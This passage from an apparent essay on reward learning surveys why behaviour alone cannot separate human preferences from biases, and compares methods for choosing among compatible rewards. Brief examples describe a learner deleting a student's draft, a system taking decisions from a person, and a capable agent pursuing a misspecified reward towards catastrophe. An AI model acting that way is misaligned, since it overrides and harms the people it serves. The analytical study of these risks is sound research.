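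They first argue that human irrationality is complex. In experiments on anchoring by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account has to give the size of this effect in every situation and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. In the degenerate accounts, the measure of how far a person falls short is trivial. The indifferent and greedy commuters never fall short by their own rewards, and the anti-greedy one loses a point at every step.

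This argument is at best incomplete. Any program that predicts what people will pay must include the effect of those digits, so the degenerate accounts include it too, as part of the policy. They leave out only the judgement that the effect is a mistake.

The paper also argues that two observers who know everything about a person's behaviour may still disagree about which of her actions are errors. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If judgements of error depend on who is judging and what they have just heard, a sensible account of the behaviour must include information that the behaviour itself doesn't contain.

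But an explanation can contain extra information without being longer. For example, the shortest program that prints a table of every eclipse over ten thousand years may well be a simulation of the Sun, Earth and Moon, which also contains the Moon's position on nights without an eclipse. Similarly, the shortest program for someone's behaviour could consist of her wants and her way of reasoning, and so include the facts about her biases without being any longer. The proved results don't exclude this.

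Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have been trying to separate wants from errors for thousands of years without finding a simple rule. This is some evidence that no simple rule exists, although nobody has found the shortest program for human behaviour either. The reviewer at first called the assumption unjustified, then found their explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

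The conjecture seems more likely than not, even without these arguments, because evolution didn't have to produce a brain with separate parts for wants and reasoning. The shortest program that reproduces what a brain does could have dozens of parts, and people would disagree about which of them to count as wants. It would be a considerable coincidence if that program separated wants from reasoning where most people would.

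Physicists also split what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and this split allows degenerate versions too, such as a law that lists everything that will ever happen. Occam's razor still seems to serve physics well, so one might object that this reasoning proves too much. In a short post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour either theory, but this makes no practical difference because both make the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences that predict the same behaviour will also keep the same relative probability for ever. But the choice between preferences matters, because a machine that maximises one set may act very differently from a machine that maximises the other.

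In an example from a reader's comment under the post, one machine infers that a man doesn't really want the coffee he drinks every morning, and that drinking it is some kind of mistake. Another infers that he really wants heroin, and that his mistake is never having tried it, because if he did, he would be happy and would behave like someone who wanted more. With suitable models of his irrationality, both machines could predict everything he does.

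### What she wants and what she expects

Mistaken beliefs and inattention, like temptation, can lead people to choose something they don't want. The woman in the canteen might take the cake because she believes it is sugar-free, or because she hasn't noticed the salad. An observer can't separate what she wants from what she believes by looking at her behaviour alone.

Suppose a woman sets out for a noodle shop that may be closed. If she thinks it is open with probability q, and noodles are worth u to her, the trip is worth q·u. That value is 9 if q = 0.9 and u = 10, and also if q = 0.45 and u = 20. Her decision to go depends only on the product, so a learner can't work out u without assuming something about q. An assistant that knows the shop is open, and can offer her another dinner worth 15, should send her to the other dinner if u is 10 and to the noodle shop if u is 20.

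A learner can infer opposite rewards from the same action, depending on what it assumes the person believes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice holds a full house that only one unlikely pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat. Bob has been betting as if he has that pair, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and Alice is perfectly rational under both, so the ambiguity can arise without any bias.

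Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give a more familiar case. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. Most people would say she misjudged how long the work would take. A learner that models impatience but not misjudgement might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

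A learner can infer a person's wants and beliefs together if it restricts the possibilities for both. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a learner that does this for people looking for a meal on a small map. On one map, Alice sets out on the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way and eats there. They model temptation as *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward t steps away might count for 1/(1 + t) of its full value.

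Suppose the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café five, and that the café is worth 10 and a doughnut 5. At the start, the café counts for 10/6 ≈ 1.7 and the doughnut for 5/4 ≈ 1.3, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the café is still two steps away and counts for 10/3 ≈ 3.3, while the doughnut counts for 5, so she goes in. The same thing happens for any doughnut value between about 3.3 and 6.7. A learner that explains her walk this way therefore concludes that she values the café more, but not by enough to walk past the doughnuts.

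On another map, Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. She may have foreseen that the doughnuts would tempt her. But her route also passes a closed noodle shop, and if she didn't know it was closed, she may have gone out for noodles and settled for the café. The learner considers both explanations. If it assumes she expected the noodle shop to be open, it infers that she likes noodles a lot. If it assumes she knew the shop was closed, her walk is no evidence of whether she likes noodles.

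Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had chosen the café twice before, and they rated temptation, or the avoidance of it, as the best explanation. In another, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations and more often cited a mistaken belief or a simple preference. The walks were nearly the same in both experiments, so the background seems to explain much of the difference.

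In a third experiment, the walker went to the doughnut shop on two trips out of three. A learner that allowed only for random noise inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts, while a learner that allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café. Of 50 people asked, 27 (54%) thought the walker preferred the café, which is only weak evidence that people agree with the second learner. Still, about half of them did not infer the preference from a simple count of trips.

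Behaviour is even harder to interpret when people act on beliefs about each other. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) point out that a player who cooperates may care about the other player, may expect a favour in return, or may have misjudged what the other player will do. They had language models play three games in which private and common interests conflict, and estimated the models' preferences together with several ways of falling short of the best choice, such as planning only one step ahead or repeating the previous move. The preferences and habits they estimated from one game helped to predict choices in the others. But their method had to assume how each model expected the other player to behave, and if that assumption was wrong, the estimated preferences could be wrong too. The tennis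 study that Rawat and Rust describe avoided this problem by taking the servers' preferences as known.

### Real people and real planners

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorem applies to people as much as to machines. Since people often agree when they infer what others want, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. These *normative assumptions*, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They relate their result to Hume's claim that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is, because in their setting the reward function describes both what a person wants and what a machine ought to pursue on her behalf.

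Introspection and asking people what they meant to do both help us interpret their behaviour, but neither avoids the need for an assumption. I know from my own experience what it is like to give in to temptation, but to generalise from it I have to assume that you are like me. When the woman in the canteen says that she wishes she had taken the salad, her remark is more behaviour to interpret, since she might be sincere or might be saying what she thinks she ought to say. The answer to the objection therefore holds, although the agreement it explains is less consistent than it first appears, as the 27 against 23 suggests.

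Another objection is that real planners are not arbitrary. People's plans depend on what they want, and people presumably plan in much the same way from one day to the next. Shah and colleagues tested how much these assumptions help a learner. They required the planner to be simple and to stay the same across many similar tasks, which counts against planners that merely reproduce each policy separately. But these requirements don't rule out reversing both the planner and the reward, because someone who always does the best thing for her reward behaves exactly like someone who always does the worst thing for the negative of that reward, however many tasks she faces.

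Behaviour alone cannot determine both what people want and how they plan, so a learner needs a further assumption. "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (2019) tried two. One was that people are close to optimal. The other was that the learner already knows what people want in some tasks, so it can study how they plan there and apply the result elsewhere. Each was enough to escape the impossibility proof, but performance was mixed. The experiments trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning the bias sometimes gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias, but the gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network's approximation. Better networks than those of 2019 might reduce that loss, but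 the learner would still need an extra assumption.

Irrationality makes values harder to learn only when the learner doesn't know what kind of planner it is watching. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a choice in which a rational person avoids a hole in the ground whichever of two rewards is larger, while an optimist risks the hole and goes for the larger reward. A learner that knew she was an optimist would therefore learn more about what she wants than it could from a rational person.

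Evidence from inside Alice's head could exclude many planners that her behaviour allows, but an AI system would need further assumptions to interpret it. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for how Alice plays her poker hand. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, and the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Anyone reading the code could easily tell which Alice wanted money, but only because the programmer gave the variables helpful names. A brain has no such labels, so someone would first have to decide which of its activity represents a chance of winning and which represents a want.

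### What normative assumptions do

Some normative assumptions are easy to miss because they seem so natural. The learner that Evans and colleagues built could model people who were tempted, ignorant or careless, but not people who tend to choose the option they value less, because the number for reliability in their formula cannot be negative. This restriction excludes every reversed account, and no record of walks could have justified it.

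Normative assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. Suppose a system shows a woman a manipulative advertisement and she buys the product. If the system assumes that she is always rational, it will conclude that she wants the product and that the advertisement helped her. If it assumes that such advertisements can override her judgement, it will conclude that she bought something she doesn't want. Armstrong and Mindermann propose defining a system as overriding a person's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her policy has high regret under her reward function. Someone must choose a planner and a reward before applying this definition. Armstrong and Mindermann also conclude from it that if she is not fully rational, a system that maximises her reward has an incentive to take decisions away from her.

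An imprecise assumption can still be useful. In the canteen example, suppose a learner takes β to be 1 and assumes that temptation never adds or subtracts more than half a unit. Then d = 1 − b must lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so the learner can tell that the woman prefers cake, but not by exactly how much. If it allows temptation to reach two units, d can be anywhere from −1 to 3, and the learner can't tell which lunch she prefers. The learner has to get the limit on temptation from something other than the canteen record.

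## How a learner selects one reward from those that fit

A value learner has to output some reward function, even when infinitely many fit the data equally well. Whatever leads it to one of them is its *inductive bias*. This may be a rule a researcher chose deliberately, such as "use the smallest numbers that work", or a side effect of how the learner represents the world. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) give the example of an agent that moves from one place to another, either because it likes the destination or because it dislikes the place it left. They find no general agreement on how to choose between such explanations. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), most methods take an arbitrary compatible reward and treat it as the true one. But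 each method arrives at that reward in its own way, so two methods can learn different values from the same behaviour.

### Choosing the widest margin

Ng and Russell's inequalities require only that the person's action be at least as good as every alternative, so a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them, because all actions tie. A *maximum-margin* method instead chooses the reward under which her actions beat the next-best alternatives by as much as possible. Shehab and colleagues relate this to opportunity cost in economics, the value of the best option a person gives up.

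Doubling every reward doubles the margin, so the method needs a limit on the size of rewards. Suppose rewards must lie between −1 and 1, and a commuter always takes the ring road rather than the toll bridge. The method assigns 1 to the ring road and −1 to the toll bridge, the strongest preference the scale allows. She may hardly care which she takes, but we can't infer that from a record in which she always makes the same choice.

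*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) adapts the idea to several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. Its method picks the reward with the largest margin between the demonstrators' average total reward and that of a baseline policy assumed to be much worse than theirs. If there is no natural baseline, a policy that chooses every action with equal probability can serve as the baseline.

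The limit placed on the weights in a reward also affects which reward the learner selects. Suppose a woman always walks home past three trees and one shop, although she could take a street with one tree and two shops. Choosing between the streets at random would take her past two trees and one and a half shops on average, so her margin over random choice is the weight on a tree minus half the weight on a shop. If each weight must lie between −1 and 1, the margin is widest with weights of 1 for trees and −1 for shops. If the squares of the weights may add up to at most 1, it is widest with weights of about 0.89 and −0.45. Both pairs explain her walks, but they can rank other streets differently. Compared with a street that has no trees or shops, a street with three trees and four shops is worse under the first pair (3 − 4 = −1) and better under the second (2.7 − 1.8 = 0.9).

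### Fixing part of the reward in advance

Economists select one reward function by assuming the reward for one action in each situation, called the anchor. Van der Laan and colleagues treat anchors as one case of a broader rule, which fixes the average reward across actions in each situation, weighted by a reference policy. Putting all the weight on one action gives an anchor, while weighting the actions equally and setting the average to zero gives a "sum-to-zero" rule. They prove that any such rule leaves exactly one reward function compatible with the behaviour.

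Different rules leave different ones. Suppose a garage manager decides each month whether to replace a bus engine, as in a well-known model that Rust published in 1987. To use invented numbers, she replaces 1% of engines in their first month and 20% of older ones, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. The two rules then give these monthly rewards:

| | Replacement as the anchor | Sum-to-zero |
|---|---|---|
| Run a new engine | 7.3 | 2.9 |
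| Replace a new engine | 0 | −2.9 |
| Run an old engine | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Replace an old engine | 0 | −1.3 |

Both columns reproduce her decisions exactly, so those decisions give no reason to prefer either one. The sum-to-zero column implies that replacing a new engine costs more than twice as much as replacing an old one, which is odd, since the price of an engine doesn't depend on the one it replaces. The anchor looks like the better rule here, but only because we know this about engine prices.

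Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit the preferences over situations and actions that the model can represent. Rawat and Rust called it far from innocuous. Both views can be right. Every noisily rational policy fits some reward with the anchor at zero, so no record of behaviour could support the anchor or prove it wrong.

Machine learning researchers have tried to make the learner find the division between reward and potential itself. In *adversarial* inverse reinforcement learning, a program imitates the person while a classifier learns to tell its steps from hers. The classifier relies on a score of the form

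g(s) + γ·h(s') − h(s),

where g is meant to be her reward and h a shaping potential. Because g depends only on the situation, this form excludes the odd bakery reward described earlier, which has different penalties for staying and for leaving.

Kang shows that when the imitation is perfect, the score equals ln π(a|s), which can be computed by counting how often she takes each action in each situation. Separating g from h requires further conditions. Her reward must depend only on the situation, the same action in the same situation must always have the same result, the situations must be suitably connected, the data must cover them, and the training must reach its exact solution. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity returns. The first is an assumption about her, and it is false if she cares about what she does as well as where she is.

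### Maximum entropy and the smallest weights

Maximum-entropy methods choose the least predictable policy among those that match certain averages in the record, such as how often the person passes the bakery. They can also be described as choosing the reward that makes the record most probable, but compatible rewards make it equally probable, so more than one reward can meet this criterion. Researchers often add *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights that usually grows with the sum of their squares. The penalty then determines which of these rewards the method selects.

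Consider a learner that scores written replies by adding a contribution for honesty to a contribution for politeness. In its data, every honest reply is polite and every dishonest reply is rude, and people value the honest, polite replies 1 unit more than the others. The data therefore fix only the sum of the two contributions:

w(honesty) + w(politeness) = 1.

Weights of 1 and 0 fit, as do 0 and 1, or even 3 and −2. The smallest squares come from 0.5 and 0.5.

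Suppose another learner's representation doubles the scale of politeness, so that a polite reply counts as 2 instead of 1. Its weights must satisfy w(honesty) + 2·w(politeness) = 1, and the smallest that do are 0.2 and 0.4. Honesty then contributes 0.2 to the score, and politeness contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. This rule divides the total in proportion to the squares of the scales, so tripling the scale of politeness would give contributions of 0.1 and 0.9.

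These learners give identical scores to every reply in the data, but they score a rude, honest reply differently. The learner with equal scales gives it 0.5, and the one that doubles the scale of politeness gives it 0.2. For a polite lie, the scores are 0.5 and 0.8, so the first learner ranks the two replies equally and the second ranks the lie higher. A learner that doubled the scale of honesty instead would give the rude, honest reply 0.8 and the polite lie 0.2.

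The same thing can happen without a penalty. The usual training method changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature. If both weights start at zero and politeness is on the doubled scale, its weight grows twice as fast as honesty's and its contribution four times as fast. Training again stops with honesty contributing 0.2 and politeness 0.8.

The starting weights also affect the final weights. With equal scales, a learner that starts with a weight of 0.6 on honesty and 0 on politeness will add 0.2 to each and finish with 0.8 and 0.2. It fits the data as well as a learner that started from zero, and more training would not change its weights because there is no error left to correct. In reward models built from a pretrained language model, that *base model* provides both the scales and most of the starting weights.

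### Fewest changes and fewest features

The result can be more extreme if the learner minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of the sum of their squares. When politeness has the doubled scale, the solution with the smallest penalty puts a weight of 0.5 on politeness and zero on honesty. An honest but rude reply then gets the same reward as a rude lie. Penalties of this kind tend to produce *sparse* solutions, in which most of the weights are zero.

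Shehab and colleagues apply sparsity to rewards that may change over time. Among the reward functions that fit the behaviour, their rule chooses the one that changes the fewest times. Suppose a tourist becomes less likely to buy a museum pass as her holiday goes on. A learner that took the logarithm of her policy as her reward would infer that she likes passes a little less each day. But her tastes may have stayed the same, since a pass is less useful when only a day or two remains. If a constant reward explains all her choices, Shehab and colleagues' rule selects it.

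If no constant reward fits the behaviour, their algorithm works backwards from the last day. It extends one constant reward over as many days as it can, starts another where the first stops fitting, and continues this way to the first day. They prove that this gives the fewest changes. They justify the rule by Occam's razor and by arguing that steadier rewards are easier to interpret and often match the structure of real tasks better. But a tourist who tired of museums day by day could leave the same record, and the rule would then infer the wrong reward for her.

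Shehab and colleagues also propose a *low-rank* rule, under which the learner looks for the smallest number of features that can explain the rewards at every time. For example, the tourist's rewards for fifty sights over ten days might all be mixtures of two features, how much art a sight has and how near the sea it is, in proportions that vary from day to day. The learner has to discover these features itself. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they solve an easier approximation.

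Both rules assume that the learner knows the person's planner. As the previous section explained, simplicity helps much less when the learner must also infer the planner.

### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every explanation before the learner sees any data. It then multiplies each probability by how likely the data would be if that explanation were true. Compatible explanations make the data equally likely, so the odds between them remain the same as in the prior.

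In the canteen example, the woman's preference for cake over salad, d, and the pull of temptation, b, must add up to 1 when β = 1. Suppose a learner's priors for d and b are independent normal distributions, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The prior mean of the sum is then 0, which is 1 too low. Because the two priors have the same variance, the learner adds half of the difference to each mean and infers that d and b are both 0.5.

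A learner that expects people to be tempted might have the same priors except for a mean of 2 for b. It expected a sum of 2 but found 1, so it lowers its estimates of d and b by half a unit each, to −0.5 and 1.5. From the same lunches, this learner estimates that she prefers salad by half a unit, while the first estimates that she prefers cake by half a unit.

More lunches would not help much. The variance of each learner's estimate of d starts at 1 and falls to about 0.60 after ten lunches and 0.501 after a thousand, but never below 0.5. As the number of lunches grows without limit, the learner that doesn't expect temptation approaches a 76% probability that she prefers cake, and the other approaches 24%. These probabilities at least show each learner's uncertainty, which a single reward would not. But if each learner had to order her lunch on these estimates alone, the first would order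 cake and the second salad.

The general formula for the estimate is

estimate of d = prior mean of d + [Var(d) / (Var(d) + Var(b))] × (observed sum − expected sum).

The learner makes the largest changes to the estimates it was least sure of. If the prior variance for b were 4 instead of 1, and both prior means were 0, the learner would attribute four fifths of the log-odds to temptation and one fifth to a liking for cake.

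The smallest-weights rule does the same calculation. Penalising the squares of the weights amounts to giving each weight a normal prior centred on zero, so a designer who adds this penalty is choosing a prior, even if she doesn't realise it. Doubling the scale of politeness multiplies the prior variance of its contribution by four, which is why politeness received four fifths of the total.

### Averages and worst cases

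A learner can also consider all the compatible rewards at once. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) divide existing methods into those that pick any compatible reward, those that plan for the worst case, and those that aim to do well on average. They favour the last approach. A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for single steps, so its average total over many reward functions equals its total under the average reward function. The learner can therefore plan once, using that average, called the *centroid*.

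The compatible rewards extend without limit, so they have no average until someone restricts their range. In the canteen example, the choice of range can change what the learner concludes. If the learner lets d range evenly from −10 to 10, with b = 1 − d, the average of d is 0 and the learner concludes that the woman has no preference. If it lets b range evenly from −10 to 10 instead, d runs from −9 to 11 and averages 1, so the learner concludes that she prefers cake.

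A common boundary keeps every reward between −1 and 1 and treats all values in that range as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior, which looks neutral, favours some policies over others before the learner has seen any data. For example, the woman might choose between a café that serves only soup and the canteen, which serves cake and salad. If the values of the three dishes are independent and follow this prior, each dish is equally likely to be her favourite. The learner therefore assigns a probability of two thirds to her going to the canteen. Lazzati and Metelli reshape the boundary so that a learner without data considers every deterministic policy equally likely.

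Their prior is not obviously more neutral. A place with more dishes is more likely to serve somebody's favourite, and a learner that ignored this would be making a strange assumption about tastes. In this example, spreading probability evenly over what she might want spreads it unevenly over what she might do, and vice versa, so someone has to decide which of the two to be neutral about.

Lazzati and Metelli take a worst-case approach in their paper on robustness. For any use of the learned reward, they pick the output whose largest possible loss, over all compatible rewards, is smallest. When the output is itself a reward function, it is the centre of the compatible set, meaning the point with the smallest distance to the furthest member. That centre may not be compatible with the data. Suppose a learner knows that a diner either loves or hates coriander, so its value to her is either 1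 or −1. The safest estimate is 0 because it can't be off by more than 1, even though the learner knows that 0 is wrong.

This approach lets the learner calculate how bad the worst case is and report when the data are too uninformative for the intended use. In their other paper, Lazzati and Metelli object that preparing for the worst can be too cautious and that the calculation is often hard.

### What no selection rule can do

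Skalse and Abate prove that no rule for choosing among compatible rewards can make the ambiguity harmless if the learner has to be right about everyone. They define an inductive bias as a function that takes the data and returns one compatible reward. If the two accounts of the canteen record were true of two different women with that same record, any such function would return the same reward for both and be wrong about at least one of them. A rule gives the right result for everyone only if every compatible reward would give that result, in which case the choice of rule doesn't matter.

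A selection rule can at best halve the worst error. If two compatible rewards are a distance D apart, any reward the learner picks must be at least D/2 from one of them, even if it lies midway between them. In most of the cases that Skalse and Abate analysed, D was either zero or very large, so halving it would make little practical difference.

A true assumption about people can help a learner select the right reward. For example, the low-rank rule should work well for people who care about few things, and a prior that expects temptation should work well for people who are often tempted. A rule that was right about 99 people in 100 would be very useful, even though it would fail the test that Skalse and Abate set. But if the records are the same for the 99 and for the exception, no one can tell from the records how many people the rule is right about.

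### Agreeing on forecasts without agreeing on values

There is a famous result that seems to promise more than this. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that Bayesians with different priors eventually make the same forecasts, provided that they agree at the start about which events have zero probability. As they watch the same record grow, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future observations shrinks towards zero. (The theorem doesn't say how long this takes.)

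The two Bayesian learners in the canteen behave as the theorem predicts. Before the first lunch, the learner with no expectation of temptation gives a 50% chance that the woman will take the cake, and the one that expects temptation gives roughly 80%. After enough lunches, both give 73%, and they agree on everything that follows from this, such as a 21% chance that she takes the cake five days in a row. But they still disagree about whether she prefers cake. The first learner's probability that she does approaches 76%, and the second's approaches 24%.

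This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns observations such as "she takes the cake on Friday", not preferences such as "she prefers cake". The lunches affect what each learner believes about her preference only by revealing the sum d + b. Once both know the sum, each still divides it between preference and temptation according to its own prior. If an unlimited record would determine her preference, as it would if both learners knew the exact strength of temptation, then by the theorem their beliefs about her preference would converge too.

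So a developer can't detect the disagreement by testing how well the learners predict new lunches at the same canteen.

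## When different learned rewards lead to different actions

Whether it matters that two learners disagree depends on what people do with the rewards they learn. Skalse and colleagues state the condition exactly. Write f(R) for the data that a person with reward function R would produce, and g(R) for what someone wants to compute from the reward, such as the best lunch to order. The use tolerates the ambiguity in the data if, for every pair of reward functions,

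f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In words: every compatible reward gives the same result as the true one.

### Acting where the data came from

The earlier table shows that every source of data is enough to find the best policy in the environment that produced it, except for noiseless comparisons, which sometimes are not.

Skalse and colleagues point out, however, that finding the best policy is not always realistic, and training often stops at one that is merely good. How the reward ranks the policies below the best one then matters too. Suppose a driver always takes the ring road. Two learners both rank it first, but one ranks the toll bridge second and the village lane last, while the other reverses them. If a system's training never discovers the ring road, the first reward will send it over the toll bridge and the second through the village.

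Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank every policy in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution of reward over successor states, and multiplication by a positive constant. Rewards learned from the same noisily rational behaviour can differ only in these ways, so they rank all policies identically. Rewards learned from the same optimal policy are usually guaranteed to agree only on which policies are best.

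### A small change in the environment

Suppose a restaurant offers pasta and a surprise menu, which is fish or lamb with equal chance. A regular customer orders the pasta 73% of the time. With β = 1, the pasta is therefore worth 1 unit more to her than the surprise menu is on average. Three learners all value the pasta at 2 and the surprise menu at 1, but they disagree about what is on the plate:

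| Learner | Fish | Lamb | Surprise menu, 50% fish | Surprise menu, 90% fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 10 | −8 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Third | −8 | 10 | 1 | −6.2 |

At first, all three would order the pasta for her. Then the restaurant changes its supplier, and the surprise menu becomes fish 90% of the time. The second learner now values the surprise menu at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−8) = 8.2 and switches to it, while the other two stay with the pasta. If the third learner is right about her, the second learner's order leaves her 8.2 units worse off.

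Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. However we assign numbers to the situation-action pairs whose consequences have changed, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives those numbers as the average rewards in the new environment.

A small change in the chance of fish can be enough to make a learner switch. If fish is worth 1 + x and lamb 1 − x, the surprise menu is worth 1 + x(2p − 1), where p is the chance of fish. At p = 0.51 this is 1 + 0.02x, so a learner with x above 50 would switch. Limiting the size of rewards helps in this example. If x can't exceed 9, no learner switches until the chance of fish passes about 56%. But the learner must also be given the unit of reward, because otherwise it can shrink all the rewards to fit within the limit.

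More data from the old kitchen would not help. Even a learner that knew the exact Q value of each order would know only the average over fish and lamb, and Skalse and colleagues show that if two rewards give the same Q values, nothing computed from those values can distinguish them.

The theorem requires rewards that can depend on the situation an action leads to. If the reward for ordering the surprise menu is the same whatever arrives, it is 1 with either supplier, and the disagreement disappears. But restricting rewards in this way is right only if the customer doesn't care what she eats.

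The restriction also protects less than it seems to. Suppose that "served fish" and "served lamb" are separate situations in which she can only eat. A learner could then assign 10 to eating the fish, −8 to eating the lamb and nothing to ordering. Each reward now depends only on a situation and an action, but the second learner still switches if we ignore the short wait for the food.

These results show that such rewards are compatible with the observed behaviour, but not whether a learner would choose them. With the pasta fixed at 2, a learner that prefers the smallest squares would choose 1 for fish and 1 for lamb. Every learner with that rule would keep ordering pasta, which is the wrong dinner for a customer who loves fish and hates lamb. Skalse and colleagues conclude that the learned reward depends mostly on the inductive bias when the old and new environments have few situations in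 common.

### A different discount

Changing how heavily a system discounts the future can have the same effect. One learner added 9 points when the woman entered the bakery and subtracted 10 when she left, and these cancel only when γ = 0.9. If a designer sets γ to 0.99 to make the assistant more patient, the two terms sum to 9 − 0.99 × 10 = −0.9. The assistant will then steer her round the bakery, while one that uses the reward without these terms will let her walk through it.

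A brief visit to a state with potential Φ adds Φ·(γ_old − γ_new). Moving the discount γ from 0.9 to 0.901 changes the value of a visit by 0.01 when the potential is 10, but by 10 when the potential is 10,000. Skalse and Abate prove that if actions affect what happens next, any change in the discount, however small, is unsafe for some compatible reward. They find this surprising because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily.

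### Measuring the distance between rewards

Comparing two reward functions number by number is a poor way to measure how much they disagree. It counts harmless changes of unit as disagreement, and it can also understate real disagreement. If one function assigns 0.01 to cake and 0 to salad, and another assigns 0 to cake and 0.01 to salad, their numbers are very close but their rankings are reversed.

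Skalse and Abate describe an earlier measure that avoids this problem, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues published in 2021. EPIC gives an upper limit on how much one can lose by optimising the wrong reward, but it doesn't account for how likely actions are to lead to particular new situations. Skalse and Abate's own family of measures, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), takes those probabilities into account.

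Computing a STARC distance between two reward functions takes three steps. The first replaces each function with a standard version, so that rewards differing only by potential shaping or redistribution become identical. The second divides each standard version by its length, which removes differences in scale. The third measures the distance between the two rescaled versions. In the version of STARC that Skalse and Abate use most, this is half the ordinary straight-line distance, so it runs from 0, when the two rewards give the same ranking of policies, to 1, when they give opposite rankings.

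Suppose the canteen adds soup to its menu. One learner values cake, soup and salad at 2, 1 and 0, and another at 1, 2 and 0. Because there is only one situation, the first step only subtracts the average, which gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). Both have length √2, and dividing them by √2 leaves them 1 apart. The STARC distance is half that, or 0.5. A learner with values of 12, 11 and 10 is at distance 0 from the first learner, and one with values of 0, 1 and 2 is at distance 1 from it.

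The distance d is useful because of what it implies about regret. Write J₁(π) for the expected total reward of policy π under R₁. If R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U·(max J₁ − min J₁)·d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is how much worse π₂ is than π₁ under R₁. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst policies under R₁, and U is a constant that depends on the environment but not on the rewards.

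If the first learner is right about the woman in the canteen, she loses 1 unit a day, out of a possible 2, when the second learner picks its favourite, soup. But the bound covers every switch that the second learner would accept, and some are worse for her. The second learner values cake every day and an even mixture of soup and salad equally, at 1 each, so it would accept a switch from the cake to the mixture. The cake is worth 2 to her and the mixture 0.5, so she would lose 1.5 units a day, three quarters of the range.

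Skalse and Abate also prove a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant. Some switch of policy that does not lower the return under R₂ must lower the return under R₁ by at least this bound. The worst-case regret, measured as a share of the range, is therefore small if and only if the STARC distance is small.

Each STARC distance applies to only one environment and one discount factor. When the surprise menu is half fish, the distance between any two of the restaurant learners is 0. When it is 90% fish, the second learner is at distance 1 from the other two, because two learners ranking only two options either agree or rank them in reverse. EPIC gives each pair of learners the same distance in both cases.

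Skalse and Abate prove that this jump is general. If the probabilities differ for even one action in one situation, or the discount differs at all, every record is compatible with rewards that are as far apart as the scale allows in the new setting. Assuming that people with unusual wants are rare would not help, because the result holds whatever the person's true reward is.

### Capable systems and imperfect rewards

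A worst-case bound covers every policy, including those that no present system would find. More capable systems can find more of these policies. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this is why a learned reward can be harmless in a weak agent and disastrous in a strong one.

They compare two agents that know nothing about what the designer wants. A robot that acts at random falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little damage. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward rearranges the world to increase that reward. They argue that when the second outcome is far worse than the first, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward for outcomes tends towards catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. A reward learned from people's choices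 can't contain more of this information than the choices do. In their model, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

The argument is about the distance between a learned reward and the true one, and it assumes that most outcomes are nearly worthless by the designer's standards. If so, two learners with slightly different errors might also lead strong agents to very different outcomes. Finding out how far neural reward models diverge under optimisation requires experiments.

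### When the rationality model is slightly wrong

The guarantees for a familiar environment assume that the learner has the right rationality model. Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the model are harmless.

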